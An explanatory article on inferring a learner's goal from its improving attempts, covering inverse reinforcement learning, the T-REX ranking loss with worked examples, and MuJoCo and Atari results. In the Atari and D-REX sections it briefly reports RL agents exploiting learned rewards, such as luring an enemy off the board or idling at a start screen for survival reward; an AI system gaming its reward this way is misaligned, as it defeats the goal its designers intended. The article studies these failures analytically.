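# Inferring a learner's goal by watching it improve

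## What does it mean to infer a goal from improvement?

Inferring a goal from improvement is a problem in machine learning. An observer watches a learner, which may be a person or a program, get better at a task over repeated attempts, and tries to work out the learner's goal from those attempts. The problem is a variant of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a goal from behaviour that is already good.

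*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the variant with a story. Bob is visiting his friend Alice's family in Japan, and Alice's grandfather decides to teach them both a traditional board game. Bob speaks only French and the other two speak only Japanese, so they can't tell him the rules. The grandfather is no expert, so Alice learns to beat him in just a few games, and Bob watches her strategy change as she improves. The question is whether Bob can deduce the rules from those changes and then find a strategy good enough to beat them both.

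Neither player is strong, so copying either of them would leave Bob a mediocre player. But he sees Alice drop some moves and keep others, and if he assumes she is improving, he can learn something about what counts as winning from those changes. Often there is no expert to watch. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* that when several programs learn side by side, each has to infer the others' goals before any of them has become an expert.

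### The vocabulary, and a corridor

The formal version replaces the board game with a Markov decision process, the standard model of a multi-step task. It has a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, the dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action), a reward function r that assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

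In a simple example, a learner moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on square 1 and goes left or right at each step; going left from square 1 leaves it where it is. It loses 1 point for every step, except that the step onto square 5 earns 10 points and ends the attempt. The squares are the states and the points are the reward.

A trajectory records one attempt as a sequence of states and, where the observer can see them, actions. Its return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 1, an attempt that goes straight down the corridor has a return of −3 + 10 = 7. An attempt that visits squares 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4 and 5 takes eight steps and has a return of −7 + 10 = 3.

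A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Its expected return, J(π), is the average return over the attempts it would produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. In the corridor, the optimal policy always goes right. To score a single action, we use Q(s,a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

The observer sees the squares, and perhaps the steps, but never the points.

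### What goes wrong with a poor demonstrator

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the standard problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". It also named the main difficulty, degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns 0 under it, so every policy is optimal and any demonstration fits. Ng and Russell's heuristic was to pick the reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse ones. Later methods choose among the candidate rewards differently. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, favours the reward whose resulting policy is as random as the demonstrations allow.

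None of this helps when the demonstrator plays badly. Suppose someone in the corridor, on reaching square 3, steps back as often as forward. A reward that makes this look near-optimal has to make stepping back worth about as much as going on. The inferred goal then includes the demonstrator's mistake, and a program trained on it has no incentive to avoid stepping back. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) called this inability to do much better than the demonstrator a critical flaw of existing IRL. They note that maximum entropy methods tolerate occasional slips but still tie the program's performance to the demonstrator's.

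A comparison between two attempts gives the observer a different kind of information. If the observer knows only that the straight run down the corridor was better than the wandering one, the reward must add up to more along the straight run. This rules out the all-zero reward, which gives 0 for both. Brown and colleagues observe that any single pair of unequally ranked attempts is enough to exclude it.

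Many rewards still pass the test. For example, a reward of −1 for each visit to square 2 gives the straight run −1 and the wandering run −3, so it ranks them correctly. But a program trained on it would push against the left-hand wall forever, because that is the only way to avoid square 2.

### Improvement, noise and shaping

Jacq and colleagues define a policy π₂ as an improvement on a policy π₁ if and only if J(π₂) > J(π₁), where J uses the learner's own reward. The observer does not know that reward, so it cannot check whether the learner improved. It has to assume that the learner improved and look for a reward under which this is true.

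The definition also concerns averages, while an observer sees single attempts. Suppose the corridor learner goes right with probability 0.5 at first and 0.8 later. Its expected return has risen, but the early policy produces a perfect straight run in about 6% of attempts, and the later policy fails to produce one in about 59%. Some early attempts will therefore beat some later ones, even though the learner's policy never got worse.

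The usual way to allow for noise of this sort is the softmax rule, which turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. For actions it gives the Boltzmann-rational policy, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write in an equivalent form:

π(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s,a′))

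Here Q assumes optimal play after the first action, and β sets how closely choices follow value. On square 4 of the corridor, going right is worth 10 and going left is worth 8, because going left adds two steps before the learner finishes. A Boltzmann-rational learner goes right 88% of the time with β = 1, 55% with β = 0.1, and 50% with β = 0.

The same rule applies to a pair of trajectories, with returns as the scores. In this form it is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. Writing G(τ) for the return of trajectory τ, the probability that a judge ranks τ₂ above τ₁ is

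P(τ₂ above τ₁) = exp G(τ₂) / (exp G(τ₁) + exp G(τ₂))

For the two corridor runs, with returns of 7 and 3, this probability is 98%. The noise slightly weakens the argument against the all-zero reward, because a reward of zero gives each ranking a probability of one half, so no single comparison can rule it out. But the evidence against it accumulates quickly. The probability that ten pairs like this one are all ranked as expected is about 0.83 under the true reward and less than 0.001 under the all-zero reward.

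Other ambiguities do not go away with more comparisons of this kind. Reward shaping adds to the reward a term built from a function of the state:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state that is zero where the task ends. (Jacq and colleagues use the same term with the sign of the function reversed and an average taken over next states.) Let Φ be the number of the square in the corridor, and 0 on square 5. Each step forward now earns an extra point, each step back loses one, and the final step loses 4. Over the straight run the extras add up to 1 + 1 + 1 − 4 = −1. Over the wandering run they also add up to −1, because each intermediate square's potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. The returns fall from 7 and 3 to 6 and 2. Every policy that gets to the end of the corridor loses the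 same one point of expected return, so a change of policy that was an improvement before the shaping is still one after it.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal, and neither does multiplying the reward by a positive constant. Any other change to the reward can lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the task. They also found that well-chosen potentials can shorten learning substantially, so shaping can affect how quickly an observer sees a learner improve. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values come from the potential, and that for a broad class of policies the two behave indistinguishably. An observer may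 therefore be unable to tell whether a learner received shaping rewards or began with better estimates, though the optimal policy is the same in both cases.

### Three assumptions about the learner

Bob must assume something about how Alice gets from her goal to her moves, because an Alice who wants to win and is getting better leaves the same record as an Alice who wants to lose and is getting worse. More generally, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that we can infer nothing useful from behaviour alone without assuming something about the procedure that turns goals into behaviour. Standard IRL assumes near-perfect play, which they consider more restrictive than necessary. Researchers who study learners have tried three other assumptions.

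One assumption is that later attempts are better than earlier ones. The observer then needs no theory of how the learner learns. It treats each attempt as better than every earlier one and fits a reward to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. T-REX, the algorithm of Brown and colleagues, does this fitting for any ranking, whether it comes from time order or from a human judge. The observer needs only the states, so it can use a video of a game screen without a record of which buttons the player pressed. It also needs no model of the task's dynamics to learn the reward. But the ordering can be wrong because, as Ramponi and colleagues remark, human learning includes mistakes that interrupt the improvement.

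A second possibility is to assume that one knows the learner's update rule, the procedure that turns its present policy into its next one. The observer can then ask which reward would have produced exactly the changes it saw. Jacq and colleagues model the learner as making soft policy improvements: the new policy applies the softmax rule to the old policy's action values, which include a bonus for keeping choices random. If the observer has two successive policies exactly, and also knows the dynamics, the discount factor and the size of the bonus, it can compute the reward up to shaping. Ramponi and colleagues assume instead that the learner climbs the gradient of its expected return,

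θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αₜ ∇J(θₜ)

where θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that specify the policy, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. In their simplest case the observer can read both θ and α, which is realistic for a program whose internals are open to inspection and for nobody else.

When the learner is a person or a closed program, the observer has to estimate its policies from behaviour, which requires enough states and actions from each stage of learning. Jacq and colleagues supplied 1,000 state-action pairs per update in a small grid world and 2,048 in simulated robot tasks. LOGEL, the algorithm of Ramponi and colleagues, also starts from trajectories sorted by stage and estimates the parameters, the learning rates and the reward from them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also uses no behavioural data beyond state-action trajectories,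 but it requires the learning rate to be small and known to the observer.

The weakest assumption is that the learner does well in the long run, by whatever route. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, have in mind cases such as a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films she likes. She may try a dozen genres, and her tenth choice may well be worse than her third. They make the assumption precise with the notion of regret, the total reward that the learner has missed by not following the best fixed policy from the start. When the learner repeatedly picks one action from the same menu, the regret after T rounds is

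T · maxₐ R(a) − [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)]

where aₜ is the action it took in round t. A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If regret stays below √T, for example, the learner has missed at most 10 points after 100 rounds, or 0.1 per round, and at most 100 points after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. Nothing in the definition forbids bad spells, and the observer needs neither the update rule nor batches of attempts sorted by stage. A single running record of states and actions is enough.

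Because the no-regret assumption is weak, it limits what the observer can infer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the observer can in general learn which action a no-regret learner prefers in each state, but nothing about how the other actions compare. They therefore also consider a stricter version, in which the learner chooses by the Boltzmann rule from its own estimates of value, and those estimates converge on the truth. This learner still takes inferior actions occasionally, the worse ones less often, so an observer who knows β can use those frequencies to estimate how much worse each action is.

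## How does a ranked set of attempts become a reward function?

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) fits a reward function to a list of attempts ordered from worst to best. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a new agent on that reward. Brown and colleagues sorted the attempts by true score in most of their tests and gave T-REX the order but not the scores, so those tests show how well the method works when the ranking is correct.

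### From clips to a reward

The reward function is a neural network, r̂, that takes in one state and outputs one number. T-REX scores an attempt by applying the network to each state and adding up the outputs. The network is trained only on which of two attempts should have the higher total, without a target value for any single state.

Twelve ranked attempts make only 66 pairs, too few to train a network on video frames. T-REX gets more pairs by comparing short clips instead of whole attempts. It picks two attempts at random, takes a clip of the same length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked attempt as better. Some labels are wrong because quality varies within an attempt, but Brown and colleagues accept these errors to get thousands of training pairs.

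For each pair, T-REX sums the network's outputs over each clip and puts the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives a probability that the second clip is the better one. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Writing Ĝ(τ) for the sum of r̂(s) over the states in τ, the loss is

L = −Σ log [ exp Ĝ(τⱼ) / (exp Ĝ(τᵢ) + exp Ĝ(τⱼ)) ]

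where the outer sum runs over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ. Training adjusts the network to make L small.

T-REX then stops training the network and uses its output as the reward for ordinary reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The new agent has to practise the task, or a simulation of it, but nobody has to rank any more attempts.

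### The loss by hand

Suppose a robot makes three attempts to move forward and covers 2, 5 and 9 metres. The reward function has a single adjustable number, the weight w, which is the reward for each metre, so an attempt's total reward is w times its distance.

With w = 0 every total is zero, every pair gets a probability of 0.5, and the loss is 3 × 0.69 = 2.08. With w = 0.5 the totals are 1, 2.5 and 4.5:

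| Pair | Difference in totals | Probability of the correct order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m above 2 m | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 9 m above 5 m | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 9 m above 2 m | 3.5 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The loss falls to 0.36. With w = −0.5, which would penalise the robot for every metre, it rises to 7.36. Training therefore raises the weight above zero, so the reward increases with distance.

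Training would also push w past 0.5. At w = 1 the loss is 0.07, and it keeps falling as w grows because no comparison contradicts another. The ranking therefore determines the sign of w but not its size, which depends on when training stops. The size doesn't change which policy is best, but badly scaled rewards can disrupt reinforcement learning, and Brown and colleagues rescaled the network's outputs before giving them to PPO.

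The loss also doesn't depend on how much better one attempt was than another. If the network could give each attempt any total, and we held the totals of the worst and best attempts fixed, the loss would be lowest when the middle attempt's total was exactly halfway between them, whether that attempt covered 3 metres or 8. The only information about the size of the gaps comes from the need to score shared states in the same way. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) makes this objection to a successor of T-REX that has the same loss. It adds that the softmax rule describes choices between distinct options, while robot trajectories are continuous and often similar. It instead measures how performance falls as noise is added to a policy, and fits the reward to that curve.

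The missing gaps may matter less than this suggests, because most of the useful information may be in the order of the attempts. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023) cites a close study of the curve-fitting method, which found that the method succeeded mainly because it treated noisier attempts as worse, not because of the particular form of the reward.

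### Scoring behaviour that no one has shown

A fourth attempt that covered 20 metres would get a total of 10 under w = 0.5, more than twice the total of the best attempt in the data. The reward can score this attempt because it increases with each metre covered. Scoring attempts better than any in the data is called reward extrapolation. It works when whatever separated the good attempts from the bad ones still matters beyond the best of them, and when the network has learned it in a form that generalises to better attempts.

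The ranking can't guarantee either condition. Consider a reward that gives 0.5 for each of the first 9 metres and nothing after that. The three original attempts get the same totals as before, and so the same loss, but the 20-metre run gets only 4.5. An agent trained on this reward gains nothing by going beyond 9 metres. A better agent also reaches states that appear in none of the attempts, where the network's output is a guess. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises T-REX for keeping its reward fixed while the agent reaches such new states.

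T-REX came without a theory of when extrapolation succeeds. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, supplied a sufficient condition for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The new agent is certain to beat the average demonstration if

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ)

Here J(π*) is the expected return of the optimal policy, J(D) is the average return of the demonstrations, and ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. The term ε_Φ measures how much the features the new agent encounters differ from those an optimal policy would encounter. If γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrations' average return must be more than 2 + ε_Φ below the optimal policy's expected return.

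An observer can't check this condition, because every quantity that matters in it depends on the true reward. A poor demonstrator widens the gap on the left, which makes the condition easier to meet if ε stays the same. But a poor demonstrator probably visits fewer of the states that a good policy needs, which would make ε larger.

The same paper explains that each ranked pair rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. If the planes pointed in random directions, each would remove about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and seven would remove 99%. Brown, Goo and Niekum concede that nobody can sample comparisons this way in practice. In the robot example, the first pair rules out every w of zero or less, and the other two rule out nothing more.

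An observer can learn things from a ranking that an expert's behaviour would not reveal. Suppose an expert has three actions and always takes the best one. Standard IRL can explain this with a reward function that gives the other two the same low value, even if one is a disaster. If the best action later stops working, an agent with that reward function has no basis for choosing between the other two. Ranked attempts that included both would have shown which was worse.

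*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what the ranking loss can recover. The paper constructs data in which some mixture of the demonstrators comes arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour. Yet under every reward that the ranking method can return, the optimal policy scores below the highest available score by at least a fixed amount. The method pools all the comparisons into one sum, and the reward that best fits this sum need not make the right policy optimal. The paper's own method keeps every reward that is compatible with a stated bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and in these examples it recovers the right set exactly. However, it also requires the observer to know roughly how bad each demonstrator is.

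### Where the clips start

In the Atari experiments, T-REX took a random clip from the worse attempt, then a random clip from the better attempt that started no earlier in the game. Without this rule, T-REX could compare the opening of a good game with a late stage of a poor one and label the opening as better, even though the poor game had got further by then. Brown and colleagues found that the rule improved results, and they thought it encouraged rewards that rise as the player makes progress.

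That encouragement is a bias unrelated to the ranking. For two games of equal length, with starting points drawn uniformly from the permitted range and clip length ignored, the clip from the worse game starts halfway through on average, and the clip from the better game starts three-quarters of the way through. A network can beat chance on such pairs just by recognising how late in the game a frame comes.

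The bias does little harm, and may even help, in a game where the player can only advance, but it causes errors when the player can lose ground. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in a capture-the-flag game between teams of simulated boats. Under the clip rule, the opening states act as a floor, so the learned reward can't fall below its starting value even when a team is two flags down and clearly worse off than at the start. If a team loses one game narrowly and another heavily, the rule can even label the end of the narrow defeat, when the team is already behind, as better than the start of the heavy one, when the score is still level.

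To fix this, they compare whole games, keeping one frame in every 40 time steps, and discard pairs whose order contradicts the final score. Another loss term ranks the last state of a won game above any opening state, and the last state of a lost game below any opening state. The resulting reward rose and fell with the captures on each side, while the reward from the older clip rule was too noisy to show them clearly. Crowley and colleagues left training an agent on this reward to future work. The real boats in their river trials followed a policy copied from human demonstrations.

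### Tests on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on three robots called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. Each robot has to move forward as fast as it can without falling. The learner was a PPO agent training on the true reward. Brown and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5 steps during its 500 steps of training and recorded one attempt from each checkpoint.

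They then withheld the good attempts. For HalfCheetah, T-REX received the worst 9 attempts in stage 1, the worst 12 in stage 2 and the worst 24 in stage 3, with similar cuts for the other robots. It trained five networks on 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips and averaged their outputs. The distances below are averages over five PPO runs. The last column gives the distance PPO reached with the true reward.

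| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The most striking result was on Hopper, where T-REX learned a reward from nine attempts, the best of which covered 3.7. A new agent trained on that reward reached 15.1, about 95% of what the true reward achieved. On HalfCheetah in stage 1, the new agent went nearly four times as far as the best demonstration, but only a quarter as far as an agent trained on the true reward. Videos of the gait help explain why. The robot crawled in the early attempts, and the new agent also crawled, only faster. T-REX produced an upright gait only when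 the demonstrations already contained one. The learned reward therefore took the demonstrated style further, but in stage 1 it did not lead to the better style that the original learner later attempted.

A larger and better set of attempts can lead to a worse result relative to the demonstrator, as happened in Ant. In stage 2, T-REX had 40 ranked attempts, the best of which covered 54.6, but its agent covered only 7.3. Behavioural cloning from observation, which imitates the observed states, reached 26.6.

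To find out when the method works, Brown and colleagues plotted the return that the learned reward gave each attempt against its true return. The attempts varied widely in quality, and many were far better than any demonstration. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two returns rose together well beyond the demonstrated range. For Ant the relation was weaker, and Brown and colleagues attribute the stage 2 failure to this. These extrapolation plots are a good diagnostic for a researcher, but an observer who doesn't know the goal can't draw them because they require the true returns.

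In these tests, the new agents trained on T-REX's learned reward plus the simulator's own control penalty, which lowers the reward when the robot uses large forces at its joints. Brown and colleagues regard the penalty as a standard safety assumption in robotics. They checked that it doesn't make the robots move forward by itself, so the learned reward must have produced the forward motion. How well the robots would have moved without the penalty is unknown.

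### Tests on Atari games

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full playthroughs from successive checkpoints of a PPO agent and ranked them by true score. For most games, they cut the playthroughs into 6,000 pairs of clips, each clip 50 to 100 observations long. They blanked out the score and the number of lives on the screen so that a network could not learn to read the score. An agent trained on short clips scored no points in Enduro, a racing game, so for that game they used thinned-out versions of whole playthroughs, much as Crowley and colleagues later did for capture the flag.

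The last column of the next table comes from a control experiment in which Brown, Goo and Niekum trained PPO agents whose only reward was +1 per time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | +1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
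| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. In five of them (Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders), the extrapolation plots also showed learned returns following the true returns beyond the demonstrated range. In a set of Space Invaders test games, the frame with the highest learned reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved.

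In Pong, the learned reward favoured long, close games. The new agent still lost on average, but by less than the best demonstration. In Q*bert, the learned reward followed the true score poorly, yet the agent scored forty times as much as the best demonstration. PPO had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily into jumping off the edge of the board. No demonstration contained this trick, so the score is poor evidence that T-REX had inferred the goal.

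The method scored no points on Hero, a maze game in which the player must blow up walls, rescue people and fight enemies. The best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. Crowley and colleagues suggest a further reason. Clips from different parts of a long task may show different subtasks, in which case there is no sensible way to rank one above the other.

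The column for +1 per step weakens the main result. Before giving the learned reward to PPO, T-REX passes it through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore receives a positive reward for every further step of play, whatever the network has learned. Brown, Goo and Niekum ran the +1-per-step control to test whether this survival bonus might explain the results of their own method, D-REX, which handles rewards in the same way. Comparing the control with the T-REX scores shows that an agent rewarded only for surviving would have beaten the best demonstration in five of the seven games tested, and T-REX itself in Beam Rider.

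A score above the best demonstration isn't enough to show that T-REX inferred a game's goal. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because in those games a player can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, and the +1 agents scored almost zero. Breakout is also evidence for T-REX, which scored 221 points there, while the +1 agent scored 69. The two sets of scores come from different papers, but both used 50 million frames of PPO training and reported the best of three runs.

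Each Atari score for T-REX is the average over 30 games from the best of three training runs. Choosing the best run requires the true score, which an observer wouldn't have, so a typical run may do worse.

T-REX needs fewer comparisons than an earlier system that also used demonstrations. Ranking 12 games takes at most 66 comparisons, all made before the agent starts to train. The earlier system used 3,400 comparisons collected during training, and its demonstrations were on average 38 times better by score than T-REX's. T-REX scored higher than that system in Breakout, Q*bert and Seaquest, and lower in Beam Rider, Enduro, Hero and Pong.

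Brown and colleagues also tried T-REX on recordings of human novices, 12 for each of five games. It beat the best novice's score in Q*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in Ms Pacman, with 551 against 1,360, and scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice had 2,600. Both are maze games with several objectives, like Hero. The researchers ranked the human recordings by score, not by date, so this experiment doesn't show whether one could infer a person's goal by watching them improve.

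### What became of the method

These results date from 2019, and researchers have since changed almost every part of T-REX except the loss. D-REX generates its own ranking by copying the demonstrator's policy and adding more and more random actions. It assumes that noisier attempts are worse and runs T-REX on the resulting order. It beat the best demonstration in all nine tasks except Pong. But its agents sometimes sat at a game's start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive, until Brown, Goo and Niekum added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

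Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025), in *TROFI*, kept the ranking by true return but changed the second stage so that the agent learns only from stored recordings, without practising the task. On twelve sets of simulated robot data and one 3D video game, the learned reward gave a total score of 1,051.9, against 1,026.4 for the true reward and 468.1 for a constant one. The learned reward surprisingly beat the true one, partly because of how they reported the results. They tried ranking 100%, 50%, 10% and 5% of the attempts, and reported the best of the four scores for each set of robot data. When the same percentage is used for all twelve sets, the robot scores add up to between 960 and 987, against 992 for the true reward.

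The ranking alone still recovered nearly all of the value of the true reward, and ranking 5% of the attempts worked as well as ranking all of them (the twelve scores add up to 963 and 960). The method did worse on a set of mixed-quality recordings of a two-legged walker, where the learned reward scored 52.7, with large differences between runs, and the true reward scored 78.1.

The largest descendant, *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), is a general-purpose reward model for robots. It is a vision-language model, which takes in video and text, trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. For successful recordings, the model learns to predict how far along the task is in each frame. Failed recordings have no progress labels, so the model learns from comparisons with better ones, as in T-REX.

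Two of its design choices address weaknesses in T-REX. Every clip has exactly eight frames, so the model can't treat a longer recording as a better one. Liang and colleagues also run parts of successful videos backwards and label the result as worse, with decreasing progress, so the model sees examples in which the reward should fall. Across their tests, the model's rewards ranked attempts by quality 14% better on average than those of earlier models, measured by rank correlation.

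The original loss is also still used. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies it to ranked records of software agents at work. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) chose T-REX over D-REX as its baseline for methods that aim to outdo their demonstrator, because D-REX adds a new way to produce the ranking but keeps the core method the same.

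## Can the order in time stand in for a ranking?

An observer without scores usually still knows when each attempt took place, and can rank the attempts by time instead, treating later ones as better.

Brown and colleagues tried this on the three simulated robots. They gave T-REX the same attempts as before, but ranked in the order the PPO learner had produced them. The table compares the resulting distances with those from the true ranking. The last column shows results for GAIL, an imitation method that trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrations.

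| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | True ranking | Time order | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

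Time order did better than the true ranking in four of the eight stages and worse in the other four. Both beat the best demonstration in seven stages. Some of the differences between the two are probably due to chance. In HalfCheetah stage 3, for instance, the time-ordered result had a standard deviation of 57. Time order's loss in Hopper stage 3 is harder to attribute to chance, because both results there varied by less than 1. In Ant stage 2, the true ranking did badly and time order did even worse.

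Brown and colleagues write that the time-ordered agents outperformed GAIL everywhere except in Ant stage 2. In their table, however, GAIL did better in Hopper stage 3, where it reached 12.6 and the time-ordered agent 11.2.

They also chose the attempts in a way that an observer could not. For Hopper stage 1, they took the nine attempts with the lowest true returns out of 100, and only then put them in time order. It is hard to tell whether this helped or hurt. It removed lucky early attempts, which time order would have ranked too low, but kept any late attempt that went badly, which time order would have ranked too high. The learner also suited ranking by time, since PPO changes its policy in small steps and was trained on the same reward throughout.

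### How often later is better

Suppose a learner's expected return rises by 1 with each attempt, and luck adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3, independently each time. The difference between two attempts that are k apart then has a mean of k and a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.24. The probability that the later attempt is the better one is

P(later is better) = F(k / 4.24)

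where F is the cumulative normal distribution. For neighbouring attempts this is 59%, not much better than a coin toss. For attempts five apart it is 88%, and for the first and last of twelve attempts it is over 99%. Averaged over all 66 pairs of twelve attempts, it is about 80%.

Time order gets about 13 of the 66 pairs wrong, and about ten of those are between attempts no more than three apart. An observer can improve accuracy by keeping only pairs at least five attempts apart, which leaves 28 pairs, about 94% of them in the right order.

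This calculation assumes steady improvement, which is the most favourable case. If the same learner stops improving after its sixth attempt, the last seven attempts are equally good on average. Time order then ranks the 21 pairs among them correctly only half the time, and the accuracy over all 66 pairs falls to 66%. A relapse can make time order worse than guessing. If the expected return drops by 3 between one attempt and the next, the later attempt is better only 24% of the time.

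### How many wrong pairs can T-REX tolerate?

Brown and colleagues measured how pairs ranked in the wrong order affect T-REX on Hopper stage 1. They started from the true ranking of the nine attempts, swapped randomly chosen neighbours in the list, and varied the number of swaps. T-REX held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs, or about five of the 36, were wrong, and then got gradually worse.

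The steadily improving learner above, with 20% of its pairs wrong, would be slightly beyond that limit. Swapping neighbours is also mild noise, because it mostly confuses attempts of similar quality. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) gives a lower limit, citing evidence that rewards fitted with the Bradley-Terry model degrade once more than 10% of the labels are wrong.

A second test used human judgements of the Atari playthroughs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched two playthroughs side by side and chose the better one. The workers had only a short description of the game's goal. Brown and colleagues collected six judgements for each pair and used the most common answer. They dropped pairs where the vote was tied or the most common answer was "not sure", which left 54 to 59 pairs per game.

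| Game | Pairs in the right order | T-REX, crowd ranking | T-REX, true ranking | Best demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 3,457 | 3,336 | 1,332 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 253 | 221 | 32 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 0 | 587 | 84 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 3 | 0 | 13,235 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −13 | −2 | −6 |
| Q*bert | 75.9% | 66,082 | 32,346 | 800 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 655 | 747 | 600 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 1,005 | 1,033 | 600 |

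The crowd judged 58.6% to 88.1% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. (The main text of the paper gives the lower end as 63%, which leaves out Enduro.) With these rankings, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

In Beam Rider, the agent scored slightly more than with the true ranking, even though more than a third of the pairs were wrong. The ranking may have contributed little, because an agent rewarded only for staying alive scores even higher in that game. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because survival alone earns almost nothing in them. The agent finished just above the best demonstration in Seaquest, where 80% of the pairs were right, but scored essentially nothing in Enduro, where 59% were right.

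Human labels can be even less accurate. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that 60% of the human labels in one dataset of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, and 55% in another, contradicted the true reward. Compared with those labels, a time-based ranking that is right 80% of the time would be a good source, although the number of errors is not all that matters.

### Scattered and systematic errors

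The crawling robot covered 2, 5 and 9 metres, with a reward of w for each metre. If someone swaps the last two attempts by mistake, the ranking puts 5 metres above 9. Two pairs then favour a positive w and one favours a negative w. No value satisfies all three, and the loss is lowest at a w of about 0.18. The error makes the reward smaller, but it still increases with distance, so the best policy does not change.

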